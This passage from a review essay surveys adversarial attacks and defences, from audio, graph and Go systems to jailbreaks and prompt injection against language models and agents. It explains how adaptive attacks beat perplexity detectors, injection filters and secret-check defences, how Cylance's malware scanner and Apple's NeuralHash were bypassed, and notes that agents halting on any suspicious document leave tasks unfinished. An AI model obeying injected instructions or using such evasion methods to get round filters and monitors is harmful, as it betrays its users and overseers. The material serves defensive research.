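1. The recogniser transcribes only the first part of the recording, for example the first half. Let $S_k$ be the result.
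2. It transcribes the whole recording. Let $S_{\{whole,k\}}$ be the portion of that transcript which covers the same part.
3. The detector calculates the word error rate between the two and flags the recording if they differ too much.

The detector transcribes the first half of a recording and compares the result with the start of the full transcript. For an ordinary recording of "I'll meet you at the station at noon", both should begin "I'll meet you at". An attacker who wants the full recording transcribed as "open the front door" optimises the added sound as a whole, so the transcript of the first half alone may not match the start of the false sentence.

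*Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (2019) describes this method as the only detector designed specifically for adversarial audio at the time, and as highly effective against traditional attacks. The method could not be moved directly from audio to image classifiers, because an image classifier returns one label for the whole picture.

The check is most convincing against attackers who don't know about it. An adaptive attacker could optimise the shortened recordings together with the full one, as Tramèr and colleagues did when they made altered images look stable under noise. Varying where the detector cuts the recording would make this harder, because the false sentence would have to stay consistent at every possible cut. But an attacker who will accept any wrong transcript may have an easier task, since errors in the first half could be the same with or without the second.

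Developers cannot assume that attacks built on other speech recognisers will fail against their own, because attacks built on public speech models also fooled privately adapted ones.

### Graph defences and weak tests

A graph neural network classifies items partly by their links to other items. For example, it might sort scientific papers into subjects by their contents and citations. An attacker can change the result by adding or removing links. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, surveyed 49 defences and found that almost none had been tested against an adaptive attack. Most designers had tested their defences on graphs altered to fool an undefended network.

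The researchers picked seven well-known defences of different types before running any experiments, then designed an attack for each. These attacks lowered measured robustness by an average of 40% compared with the usual tests. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended network, and most of the rest made little difference.

The weaknesses were often easy to see once someone looked. Jaccard-GCN removes links between items that have little in common, because earlier attacks tended to add such links. An attacker can avoid adding them, and the researchers had a working attack in about half an hour. SVD-GCN keeps only the main patterns in the network of links, rather like an image filter that removes fine detail. The researchers broke it in three days by replacing the filtering step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, which led the attack towards changes that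 the filter would keep. Changing 2% of the links reduced accuracy to below 24% on one of the two collections of papers.

Athalye and colleagues had used the same kind of approximation against image defences such as thermometer encoding, so the techniques for breaking defences carried over from images to graphs better than most of the defences Mujkanovic and colleagues tested. However, their study left out adversarial training, so it doesn't show how well the best image defence works on graphs.

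If an attacker has altered too many of a graph's links, the defender can ignore them and classify each item by its contents alone. When measuring robustness, the researchers therefore counted only how far a defence's accuracy exceeded that of a simple network with no access to the links.

In research on backdoors, a related threat, few defences have been tested in more than one domain. In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with a model's training so that a chosen trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image, later makes the model misbehave. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and counted 140 defences for a single domain and 20 for several, such as images and text. Of the 20, 70% work on the model's weights, compared with 44.3% of the 140. This makes sense, because a check on the weights depends less on what the inputs look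 like.

A defence against backdoors doesn't stop an attacker who alters the inputs to a model that has no backdoor, so these counts aren't direct evidence about adversarial training. But they give an idea of how rarely researchers check whether a defence is general. Images dominate this field too, and researchers tested over 73% of the defences on MNIST or CIFAR-10. When Abad and colleagues ran 16 of the defences on image datasets of increasing difficulty, only one still stopped the attacks on ImageNet without ruining accuracy on clean images.

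### Go, where valid attacks are easy to generate

Go avoids most of the difficulties of malware. Software can instantly check whether a move is legal, the rules don't change, and an attacker can learn by playing, without gradients. Attacks need no perturbation budget, because an adversarial input is a board position reached by legal moves. Playing well also doesn't fundamentally conflict with being hard to exploit.

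Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest openly available Go program. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and it plays better with more search. The researchers trained an opponent by having it play KataGo repeatedly and learn only from its own moves, which took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. The opponent lost to human amateurs but beat KataGo playing without search in 99.9% of games, by getting it to pass too early and end the game while KataGo was behind.

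The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result. A new opponent trained against this version found a different weakness. It lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones, which KataGo failed to protect from capture. This cyclic attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs, and human experts learned to carry it out.

KataGo's developer responded with adversarial training, starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions with such rings. The resulting program reliably beat the original attacker. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions against newly trained attackers and also tried two defences of their own. The table gives the attackers' win rates and the number of positions KataGo examined per move, which measures how much it searched.

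| Version of KataGo | Attacker | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | Premature passing | None | 99.9% |
| 2022, with passing rule | Cyclic | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| 2022, no defence | Cyclic | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| May 2023, adversarial training | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, more adversarial training | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
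| December 2023, more adversarial training | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, further positions added | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained cyclic | 512 | 81% |

In the "gift" attack, the opponent sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. KataGo plays as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids it. The attack became less effective when KataGo searched more deeply.

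The researchers first defended the Go program KataGo with nine rounds of training. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. With enough search, the final version lost only a few percent of its games to attackers it had trained against. But it lost to a new attacker that had never seen the intermediate versions and was trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train KataGo.

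The other defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from how convolutional networks process the board. The transformer played at professional level but also lost to cyclic attacks.

These defences reduced how often attackers won when the defended programs searched deeply. But almost all the successful attacks were variants of the same trick, with rings of different sizes, in different places or with different stones inside. People find the variants about equally easy to handle, whereas KataGo had to learn them almost one by one. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is its usual training, in which it plays against copies of itself and so meets little variety. KataGo trained on many real examples of the attack and still did not learn the general rule, so the difficulty of generating valid attacks can't be the whole reason why defences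 fail outside image classification.

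## Did defences carry over to language models?

The rules of Go limit an attacker to legal moves, but a language model accepts any text. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and writes its answer one token at a time. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and in a jailbreak, a user gets the model to comply anyway. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. The attacker hides instructions in something the model reads for the user, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them. Injection is most dangerous for agents, which are language models that can use tools to do things like send messages or move money.

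### How text differs from images

As with text classifiers, an attacker has to swap whole tokens and test the result, with only rough guidance from the gradient. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* that automated attacks on language models require 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacks on images.

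There is also no agreed definition of a small change to a prompt. Nobody compares a jailbreak with an innocent original, so the attacker gains little by hiding the change, and the jailbreak can be as long as the model's input limit allows. Jain and colleagues propose limiting the attacker's computation instead, measured by how many times the attacker may run the model.

A language model can give countless acceptable answers and countless harmful ones, so someone has to judge whether an attack succeeded, whereas an image classifier's answer is either correct or incorrect. The best response also depends on the attack. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PIPETTE* that a model can simply refuse a jailbreak, but an agent that encounters an injection should ignore the hidden instructions, use the rest of the document and finish the user's task. An agent that stops whenever a document looks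 suspicious is protected from injection but leaves the user's task unfinished.

Finally, attackers can write in plain language. For images, a simple algorithm finds adversarial inputs far better than any person could, but Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Attacker Moves Second* that skilled people using trial and error routinely outdo algorithms at attacking language models.

### A first trial of image-style defences

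Jain and colleagues tested a detector, two kinds of preprocessing and adversarial training on small open language models. The attack they defended against, published earlier in 2023 by Andy Zou and colleagues, uses an optimiser to find 20 tokens, usually gibberish, that make a model comply with a harmful request. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 79% of the time on a model called Vicuna and 96% on another called Guanaco.

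The detector measures how surprising a prompt is to the language model. For a prompt $X$ with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the logarithm of its perplexity is

$$\log \mathrm{ppl}(X) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

Gibberish has high perplexity because its tokens are hard to predict from the ones before. The researchers set the detector's perplexity threshold just high enough to let through every harmful request in a standard collection when no attack was attached. At that threshold, the detector caught nearly every attack.

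They also tried an adaptive attack, which looks for tokens that are both effective and unsurprising by minimising

$$(1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{ppl}} .$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the attacks almost always got past the basic detector, but only 20% got past a stricter version that checks ten tokens at a time. Shortening the attack from twenty tokens to ten raised this to only 32%, and a larger $\alpha$ made the attack useless. Image attackers can usually fool a model and evade a detector at the same time with ease. However, the stricter detector also flagged about 9% of ordinary prompts.

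The first kind of preprocessing resembles purification. A second language model paraphrases each prompt, which tends to drop the gibberish. On Vicuna, this reduced the attack's success rate from 79% to 5%, the same as for harmful requests with no attack attached. On Guanaco, the success rate fell from 96% to 33%, compared with 31% for no attack. The quality of answers to ordinary requests dropped by 10% to 15%. The researchers found an input that one paraphraser turned into exactly the tokens they wanted, so an attacker with full access to the paraphraser could defeat this defence.

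The second kind splits words into smaller tokens at random. It lowered the attack's success rate on Vicuna and Guanaco to 52%, but raised it on a third model, Falcon, from 70% to 78%. It also increased the share of harmful requests that Vicuna complied with when no attack was attached, from 6% to 11%.

Adversarial training did worst. The CIFAR-10 procedure needs seven gradient steps to attack an image, but a single text attack can take hours on several processors. For a fifth of the training examples, the researchers therefore used harmful prompts that people had written earlier, with refusals as the correct answers. The automated attack still succeeded 95% to 96% of the time, compared with 96% before. When the researchers also penalised harmful answers, the model ended up repeating a single token.

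This was the reverse of what happened with images, where adversarial training remained effective and most detectors and purifiers failed. Jain and colleagues attributed the difference to weak text optimisers and warned that better ones might remove it. Their detector and paraphraser also relied on the attack being gibberish. A fluent argument written by a person has low perplexity, and a faithful paraphrase would preserve it.

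### Twelve defences against stronger attacks

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 newer defences. For most of these, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers picked the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence. One kind of attack used gradients. Another used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write successful attacks. A third was a genetic search in which a language model suggested the variations. The researchers also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break some of the defences.

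| Kind of defence | Defence | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | Spotlighting | above 95% |
| Added instructions | Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| Added instructions | RPO | 98% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Training on attacks | StruQ | 100% |
| Training on attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI Detector | above 90% |
| Filter | PromptGuard | above 90% |
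| Filter | Model Armor | above 90% |
| Filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Secret check | Data Sentinel | about as easy to redirect as an undefended model |
| Secret check | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works |

The first three defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting marks the trusted text and tells the model to attend to it, while Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Attackers succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two defences on a fixed set of attacks in AgentDojo, a test bed of everyday agent tasks. RPO automatically searches for an instruction that stops known jailbreaks.

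The next three defences train the model itself on attacks. MetaSecAlign had the most striking reversal. Its designers reported that AgentDojo's fixed injection attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the genetic search succeeded 96% of the time in the same setting.

The four filters are separate classifiers that block text they label unsafe, and at least three of them are small models based on BERT. Many of the successful injections looked like ordinary business messages, so a filter strict enough to stop them would also block many harmless ones. The attacker in these tests could see the filter's confidence score, which a real attacker may not be able to see. But people in the competition, who had less feedback, still produced 123 successful injections under the strictest setting.

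The same filters appear far more effective against fixed attacks. In tests by He and colleagues with a small language model, injections succeeded 3.3% of the time on average with PIGuard and 10.3% with PromptGuard. These filters discard the whole suspicious document, so the agent completed the user's task in only 34% of attacked cases with PIGuard and 26% with PromptGuard, compared with 44% without a filter.

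The last two defences rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel has a detector model read the suspicious text and then repeat a secret word, and treats a failure as a sign that the text has taken control of the model. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different task and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions in both runs. The search beat MELON 76% of the time, although it used no information about how MELON worked.

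On a selected subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the people in the competition collectively succeeded every time. The comparison is uneven because it sets hundreds of people against one program, but it shows that a defence can withstand a strong automated attack and still fail against a person.

The defences in the table can't be ranked against each other, because the researchers mostly tested each one on the benchmark its designers had used. They also gave the attacker plenty of computing power. Jain and colleagues, by contrast, would count a defence as real protection if breaking it took a lot of computing. Nasr and colleagues reply that a defence is not secure if a cluster of processors can break it in a day. The answer probably depends on what the attacker stands to gain. A day of computing may be too expensive for hijacking one email account but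 worth paying for if the injection works on thousands of them.

Nasr and colleagues draw a parallel with image classifiers to explain why the trained defences failed. Classifiers trained on a fixed set of altered images, or on weak attacks, resisted little else, and only training on freshly generated attacks made them robust. A language model trained on a fixed collection of jailbreaks would probably fail in the same way.

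The parallel fits the results, but Nasr and colleagues did not test whether training a language model on fresh attacks would have worked. The Go experiments give some reason for doubt, since KataGo still lost to a new attacker after nine rounds of such training.

### More attacks or more kinds of attack

*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, November 2026) reported that agents trained on a larger collection of injections were easier to hijack in three of four tests. The study behind the report, *PIPETTE*, ran two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against small language models on 560 practice tasks and kept every injection that worked. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282.

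They then trained the model on each collection in two ways. In imitation training, the model learns to act on attacked documents as the original model had acted on clean ones. In reinforcement learning, it gets a reward for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. The researchers tested each trained agent on 40 new tasks with three attacks not used in its training. The table shows how often the most successful of the three attacks worked. The last column is for a third attacker, part of the researchers' own system, PIPETTE.

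| Model and training | RL-Hammer's injections | PISmith's injections | PIPETTE's injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

The reported finding comes mostly from the first row, where attackers hijacked one agent on 19 of the 40 tasks and the other on 11. In the other rows, the first two columns differ by only one or two tasks. The two collections for Llama-8B were almost the same size, at 1,783 and 1,671 injections. Both agents were trained, so the comparison doesn't show that training made either of them easier to hijack than an untrained one. According to Zorz, the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them, which makes the rates higher than on typical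 tasks.

PIPETTE's collection was the largest of the three, with 8,299 injections for Qwen3-4B, and gave the best protection in every row, so size itself did no harm. He and colleagues think variety made the difference. An attacker trained only to succeed tends to find one trick and reword it thousands of times. RL-Hammer and PISmith both include measures to encourage variety, but these are based on wording, so changing capitalisation can be enough to satisfy them.

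PIPETTE tries to measure variety in the tricks themselves. A language model describes how each successful injection misleads the agent, leaving out details of the task, and software turns each description into a list of numbers. With these lists as the columns of a matrix $X$, the system solves

$$\min_{D,\,\Gamma}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|X - D\Gamma\|_F^2 + \alpha\,\|\Gamma\|_{1,1} .$$

Each column of $D$ stands for a basic trick, and $\Gamma$ records how much of each trick an injection uses. The first term makes the tricks reproduce the descriptions closely, and the second makes each description use only a few of them. For a new injection, another language model grades how completely the known tricks explain it, on a scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The attacker then gets an extra reward of

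$$r = \begin{cases} 1 - \text{grade} & \text{if the injection works} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

so a reworded version of an old trick earns almost nothing extra.

By this measure, the tricks in RL-Hammer's collection for Qwen3-4B got a grade of only about 0.20 for how well they explained a separate set of attacks, and more training barely raised it. The tricks in PIPETTE's collection got about 0.60. This difference supports the explanation, but the collections also differed in size and in how the researchers sampled them, and a language model assigned the grades.

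Like other defences, imitation training on RL-Hammer's injections made the models worse at ordinary tasks. The share that Qwen3-4B completed fell from 62% to 49%, and Llama-8B's fell from 40% to 15%. PIPETTE's full training method avoids this by also scoring individual tokens. It rewards those that the model would be more likely to write if someone had pointed out the injection and told it to carry on with the user's task. With this method, Qwen3-4B completed 65% of ordinary tasks.

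Two attacks that revised their injections over about 250 attempts succeeded on 0% to 10% of the 40 tasks against agents trained with the full method. One of these agents was GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that OpenAI had already trained to put trusted instructions first. The stronger attack hijacked it on 92.5% of the tasks before the new training and 10% afterwards.

However, these attacks were weaker than those of Nasr and colleagues. They relied on small language models and had no instructions aimed at PIPETTE. The stronger one hijacked a version of MetaSecAlign on only 12.5% of tasks, whereas Nasr and colleagues reached 96%. It hijacked the undefended version of the same model on just 17.5%, so a low rate on that model is little evidence of how well the defence works. PIPETTE's results on the two larger models are better evidence, because the same attack worked well on those models before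 the training.

### Jailbreak classifiers for robots

Filters can also fail when the attack stays the same but what counts as a harmful request changes. An instruction to drive forward is harmless to a chatbot but dangerous to a car with a pedestrian in front of it. In *Preventing Robotic Jailbreaking via Multimodal Domain Adaptation*, Marchiori, Sinha and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on general collections of safe questions and jailbreaks, then tested them on instructions for a self-driving car, a boat and a four-legged robot. Half the test instructions were unsafe, so guessing would score 50%.

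| Robot | Classifier that reads the text | Classifier that reads the text and sees the camera image |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 56.2% | 52.2% |
| Boat | 73.0% | 53.0% |
| Four-legged robot | 57.2% | 57.8% |

The researchers then adapted the classifier using only harmless examples from the robots, because collections of robot jailbreaks hardly exist. They gave more weight to general examples that resembled the robot data. They also rescaled the numbers that represent each general example so that they varied together in the same way as the robots' numbers do. If $C_g$ and $C_r$ are the covariance matrices of the general and robot data, the rescaling is in essence

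$$x' = C_r^{1/2}\, C_g^{-1/2}\, x .$$

Together with a better way of combining text and image, this caught an average of 98.85% of the jailbreaks.

One result casts doubt on that figure. With one choice of image and text model, the adapted classifier scored 0% on the car, which means it separated safe from unsafe instructions completely but swapped the labels. Marchiori and colleagues note that reversing its answers would make it perfect, but a designer with no robot jailbreaks to test on wouldn't know to reverse them. The classifier may have been recognising a difference in style, since a language model wrote the unsafe instructions and many of the safe ones came from existing collections. The researchers did not test attackers who adapt to the classifier.

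Some larger general-purpose models did not need the adaptation. When the researchers asked two versions of Google's Gemma 3 whether each instruction for the car was a jailbreak, both were right every time. But they took 10 to 17 seconds when given all the camera frames, which is too slow for a moving car. The adapted classifier took 0.08 seconds.

### Robust image encoders inside larger models

Image defences have a better chance of carrying over to language models that also accept images, because the attacker is again limited by a pixel budget. In these models, an image encoder, often CLIP, turns the picture into numbers for the language model. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) asked which robust encoders remain useful inside a larger model. They built versions of LLaVA with different encoders and attacked the images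 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

The table gives averages for two captioning tests and four question-answering tests. The caption score measures agreement with human-written captions. It is not a percentage, and higher is better.

| Image encoder | Captions, no attack | Captions, under attack | Questions, no attack | Questions, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0.0% |
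| Robust classifier trained only on ImageNet | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
| CLIP fine-tuned with FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Adversarially trained on images with text, then on ImageNet | 85.7 | 34.4 | 45.8% | 22.4% |
| Adversarially trained on images with text only | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |

The encoder in the last row kept much of its protection and lost little accuracy on unaltered images. FARE did less well, which Malik and colleagues attribute to its requirement that the encoder's output stay close to the original CLIP's. This requirement makes the encoder easy to swap into an existing model but limits how much it can change.

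They conclude that adversarial training on images paired with text does more than scale alone to make an encoder carry over. The last two rows support this, since further training on ImageNet did not help, even in a larger encoder. But the classifier trained only on ImageNet was smaller and had seen far less data, so its poor result could come from either the kind of data or the amount.

A cheap test can pick out the good encoders in advance. Let $\phi_r(x)$ be the robust encoder's output for an image and $\phi_c(x)$ the ordinary CLIP's. The researchers find the matrix $W$ that minimises the average of

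$$1 - \cos\big(\phi_c(x),\, W\phi_r(x)\big),$$

and then measure how well the converted output classifies attacked images from collections it wasn't trained on. The encoders that did well here also did well inside LLaVA.

Adversarial training of the whole vision-language model worked only when it started from a good encoder. With ordinary CLIP as the encoder, it lowered the caption score on unaltered images from 100.3 to 54.8 and left the captioning and question-answering scores under attack at zero. With the best encoder, it raised question-answering accuracy under attack from 25.9% to 30.2% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 2.5 points. Training the encoder further at this stage damaged it, giving a caption score under attack of 35.1 instead of 43.5.

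The robust models also produced much less toxic text when attackers paired altered images with harmful requests, although nobody had trained them against jailbreaks. The protection carried over to a new attack goal, but the attack still relied on small changes to pixels, and a robust image encoder does not protect against jailbreaks written in words.

Malik and colleagues also tried adding random noise to each image before passing it to an ordinary LLaVA. This restored much of the model's performance, even against an attacker who averaged over many noisy copies, as Athalye and colleagues had done to beat random resizing. It did not protect against attackers with full knowledge who adapted completely to the defence.

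The same caution applies to a comparison in *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu and Zhang, 2026). Under a ten-step gradient attack of size 1/255, defences that left CLIP's weights unchanged mostly beat those that retrained it. The best of them kept 77% accuracy on pictures of pets, compared with 31% for FARE, which retrains CLIP. Protection again varied widely between datasets. FARE's accuracy under attack was 51% on common objects but 1.4% on types of aircraft.

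### Do recent models resist adaptive attacks?

The defences that Nasr and colleagues broke were mostly research defences from 2025 or earlier, and developers report large gains since. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the latest models already score close to the maximum on commonly used robustness tests. OpenAI therefore trained an automated attacker, also called GPT-Red, through self-play, and uses the weaknesses that the attacker finds to improve its models. Training against an attacker that keeps learning is closer to the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues than training against a fixed list of jailbreaks is.

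*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, October 2026) reports OpenAI's own results for the model, which resisted 99.99% of direct attempts to override its instructions and 97.13% of injections hidden in outside material. So nearly 3 in 100 hidden injections still worked, which is a lot for an agent that reads thousands of documents.

Anthropic publishes some results for attackers who adapt and try repeatedly. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's testing, attack success depended heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reported that a prompt injection attack failed in all 200 attempts when the model was writing code. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards.

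If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attacker's overall chance would pass 78.6% after eight attempts, since $1 - 0.822^8 \approx 0.79$, and success would be almost certain by the 200th. The model must therefore have resisted some of the attacks consistently. Still, a test that allowed only one attempt would have badly understated the danger.

Later figures for coding are also low. According to Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5, as quoted by the consultancy Digital Applied (2026), adaptive attacks with 200 attempts per scenario had a success rate of 0.41% against Fable 5, compared with 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8. The older Opus 4.6 scored 0%, so the test probably became harder in between, and figures from different cards may not be comparable. Anthropic also reports that Claude Mythos 5, released alongside Fable 5 in June 2026, had the best result so far on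 a prompt injection benchmark run by Gray Swan, an outside company.

Some outside evidence on jailbreaks comes from *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which describes hundreds of thousands of automated attempts on Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, covering 7,826 harmful requests. The study counted an attempt as a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed. The three models resisted most attacks, and fixed tricks for disguising a request had almost stopped working. Most of the remaining successes came from attacks that revised themselves in response to the model's answers. An earlier version of the study, *Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), used three judges and found that the strongest of these attacks worked on Opus 4.8 for 11.5% of the requests.

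That is far below the rates above 90% that Nasr and colleagues reached, so the gains seem to extend to adaptive attacks that are automated, at least. But the two studies used different attacks and goals, and Nasr and colleagues found that people could succeed where automated search had failed. For prompt injection, PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on the leading models of every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, in long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor has an interest in finding weaknesses because it sells security products, and the developers have an interest in reporting few.

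## What follows for learned components that guard a system?

Many of the models that attackers have fooled are guards, which exist to stop people who want to get past them. They include malware scanners, spam filters, deepfake detectors and guard models, which are classifiers that screen another system's inputs or outputs. An ordinary classifier's error rate on a representative sample predicts how often it will fail in use. A guard's error rate is a much weaker predictor, because attackers look for inputs it gets wrong. They can usually try again after a failure, and once an attack works, they or others can reuse it, including on other targets, until somebody fixes the guard.

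### Repeated attempts and rare attacks

Suppose that each attempt to get past a filter has an independent 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63,$$

and after 300 attempts it is 95%.

Real attempts are not independent, which can make these figures too high or too low. Someone who rewords the same failed trick a hundred times may fail every time, because the filter responds to what all the versions have in common. But an attacker who learns from each failure makes better attempts, and once a trick has worked, it will probably work again.

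Persistence helped attackers in a public test in February 2025. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent a week trying to make a guarded chatbot answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. If successes had been equally likely on every day, the chance of all four falling in the last two days would have been $(2/7)^4$, or about 0.7%. These people may have succeeded late because they learned from earlier attempts, but the eight questions also took time to work through, and Anthropic announced cash prizes on the third day.

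False alarms are the other difficulty, because attacks are rare compared with ordinary traffic. Suppose that a million messages include 100 attacks, and that a filter catches 99% of attacks but also flags 1% of harmless messages. It catches 99 attacks and raises 9,999 false alarms, so the chance that any given alarm is real is

$$\frac{99}{99 + 9{,}999} \approx 1\%.$$

If the filter blocks messages automatically, it blocks about 10,000 harmless ones. If people review the alarms, they read about 100 harmless messages for every attack they find. Half of the alarms would be real only if the filter flagged just one in 10,000 harmless messages. When attackers adapt, the detection rate falls while the false alarms continue.

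### Two guards that researchers bypassed

In July 2019, researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber showed how to get malware past CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that used a neural network to classify programs. They added certain strings of text to the end of a malicious file and left the program unchanged. TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* reports that this worked on all ten of the leading malicious programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. Spammers used much the same trick against spam filters in the early 2000s by padding their messages with innocent words.

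The CERT Coordination Center's public warning, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), reports that the bypass succeeded about 85% of the time in the researchers' tests and 50% in Cylance's own. It also warns that even unsophisticated attackers could use the bypass, because they would not have to rewrite any malware. BlackBerry (2019), which owned Cylance, replied that the bypass was not universal and affected only one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances.

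Cylance released a fix within three days. It removed the features that were easiest to manipulate, added checks for tampering, and changed the model to detect when a few features had too much influence. The CERT Coordination Center expected this to stop the published strings and make similar tricks harder to find. But it judged that the remaining features almost certainly still gave attackers enough freedom to evade detection, and that the researchers' method of finding weak features would probably work on other companies' products.

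Image-matching systems can miss forbidden images or flag innocent ones. In August 2021, Apple announced a plan to check photographs being uploaded to its cloud storage against a database of known child abuse images. The check relied on NeuralHash, a network that turns a picture into a short code and is meant to give resized or recompressed copies the same code. Within weeks, outsiders had extracted the network from Apple's software and produced unrelated pictures with matching codes, so an attacker could make an innocent image raise an alarm against someone else. Researchers also found that slight alterations could change a picture's code and prevent a match, which would let an attacker hide a forbidden image. Apple said that the extracted version was not the final one and that further checks would follow a match. It later dropped the plan, so NeuralHash never screened users' photographs.

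Both guards ran on the user's own device, so an attacker could study a copy and test changes on it without anyone noticing.

### Do real attackers use these methods?

Researchers found both of these weaknesses and published them, so the cases don't show that criminals use such methods. Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that attackers mostly rely on simpler means. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese's team worked with industry and could not identify any attacker who computed gradients to evade a real system.

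*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) explains why this is plausible for network intrusion detectors. An outside attacker can't see the detector's weights, the detector isn't built to answer outsiders' queries, and its input features are tightly linked. The paper attributes to Apruzzese and colleagues the view that the most practical attacks are blind changes, which require neither knowledge of the model nor queries to it. The commercial phishing detector that Vassilev and colleagues describe fits this view, since its attackers used only simple tricks.

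*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews well-known "real-world" cases, mostly from the public collection MITRE ATLAS, and finds that many of them don't show a real risk. In some, the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wants. In others, academics attacked a working product without malice, and it is unclear who else would want to. The paper argues that measures elsewhere in the system can often manage the risk more cheaply than a robust model can. The cars that remembered stop signs are an example, because their memory would make it harder to hide a sign from them whether or not their sign detector was robust.

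The evidence that attackers don't compute gradients is weaker than it sounds, because you can't tell from an altered file how someone made it. The phishing pages also came from samples the detector had marked as uncertain, which would have excluded any attack that got a confident "harmless" rating.

Attackers can also search without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that they could try random changes and keep the best ones, much as a gradient attack does but with less guidance. The argument therefore supports testing a guard against crude tricks first, but doesn't justify skipping the stronger tests. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) adds that attackers of a deployed system have methods other than adversarial inputs.

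### Constitutional classifiers

The best evidence that a learned guard can work comes from Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which stop its chatbot, Claude, from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the first version. The "constitution" is a list of rules in plain language. It permits some kinds of content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbids others, such as advice on acquiring restricted chemicals. The developers turn it into a guard in four steps:

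1. A language model writes requests and answers that cover every permitted and forbidden category.
2. Software varies these examples by translating them, rephrasing them or putting them in the style of known jailbreaks. A language model also invents new attacks.
3. The developers train one classifier on the inputs and another on the outputs. They include a large stock of harmless material to limit false alarms.
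4. In use, the output classifier estimates after every token whether the complete answer will be harmful, and stops the answer as soon as its estimate passes a threshold.

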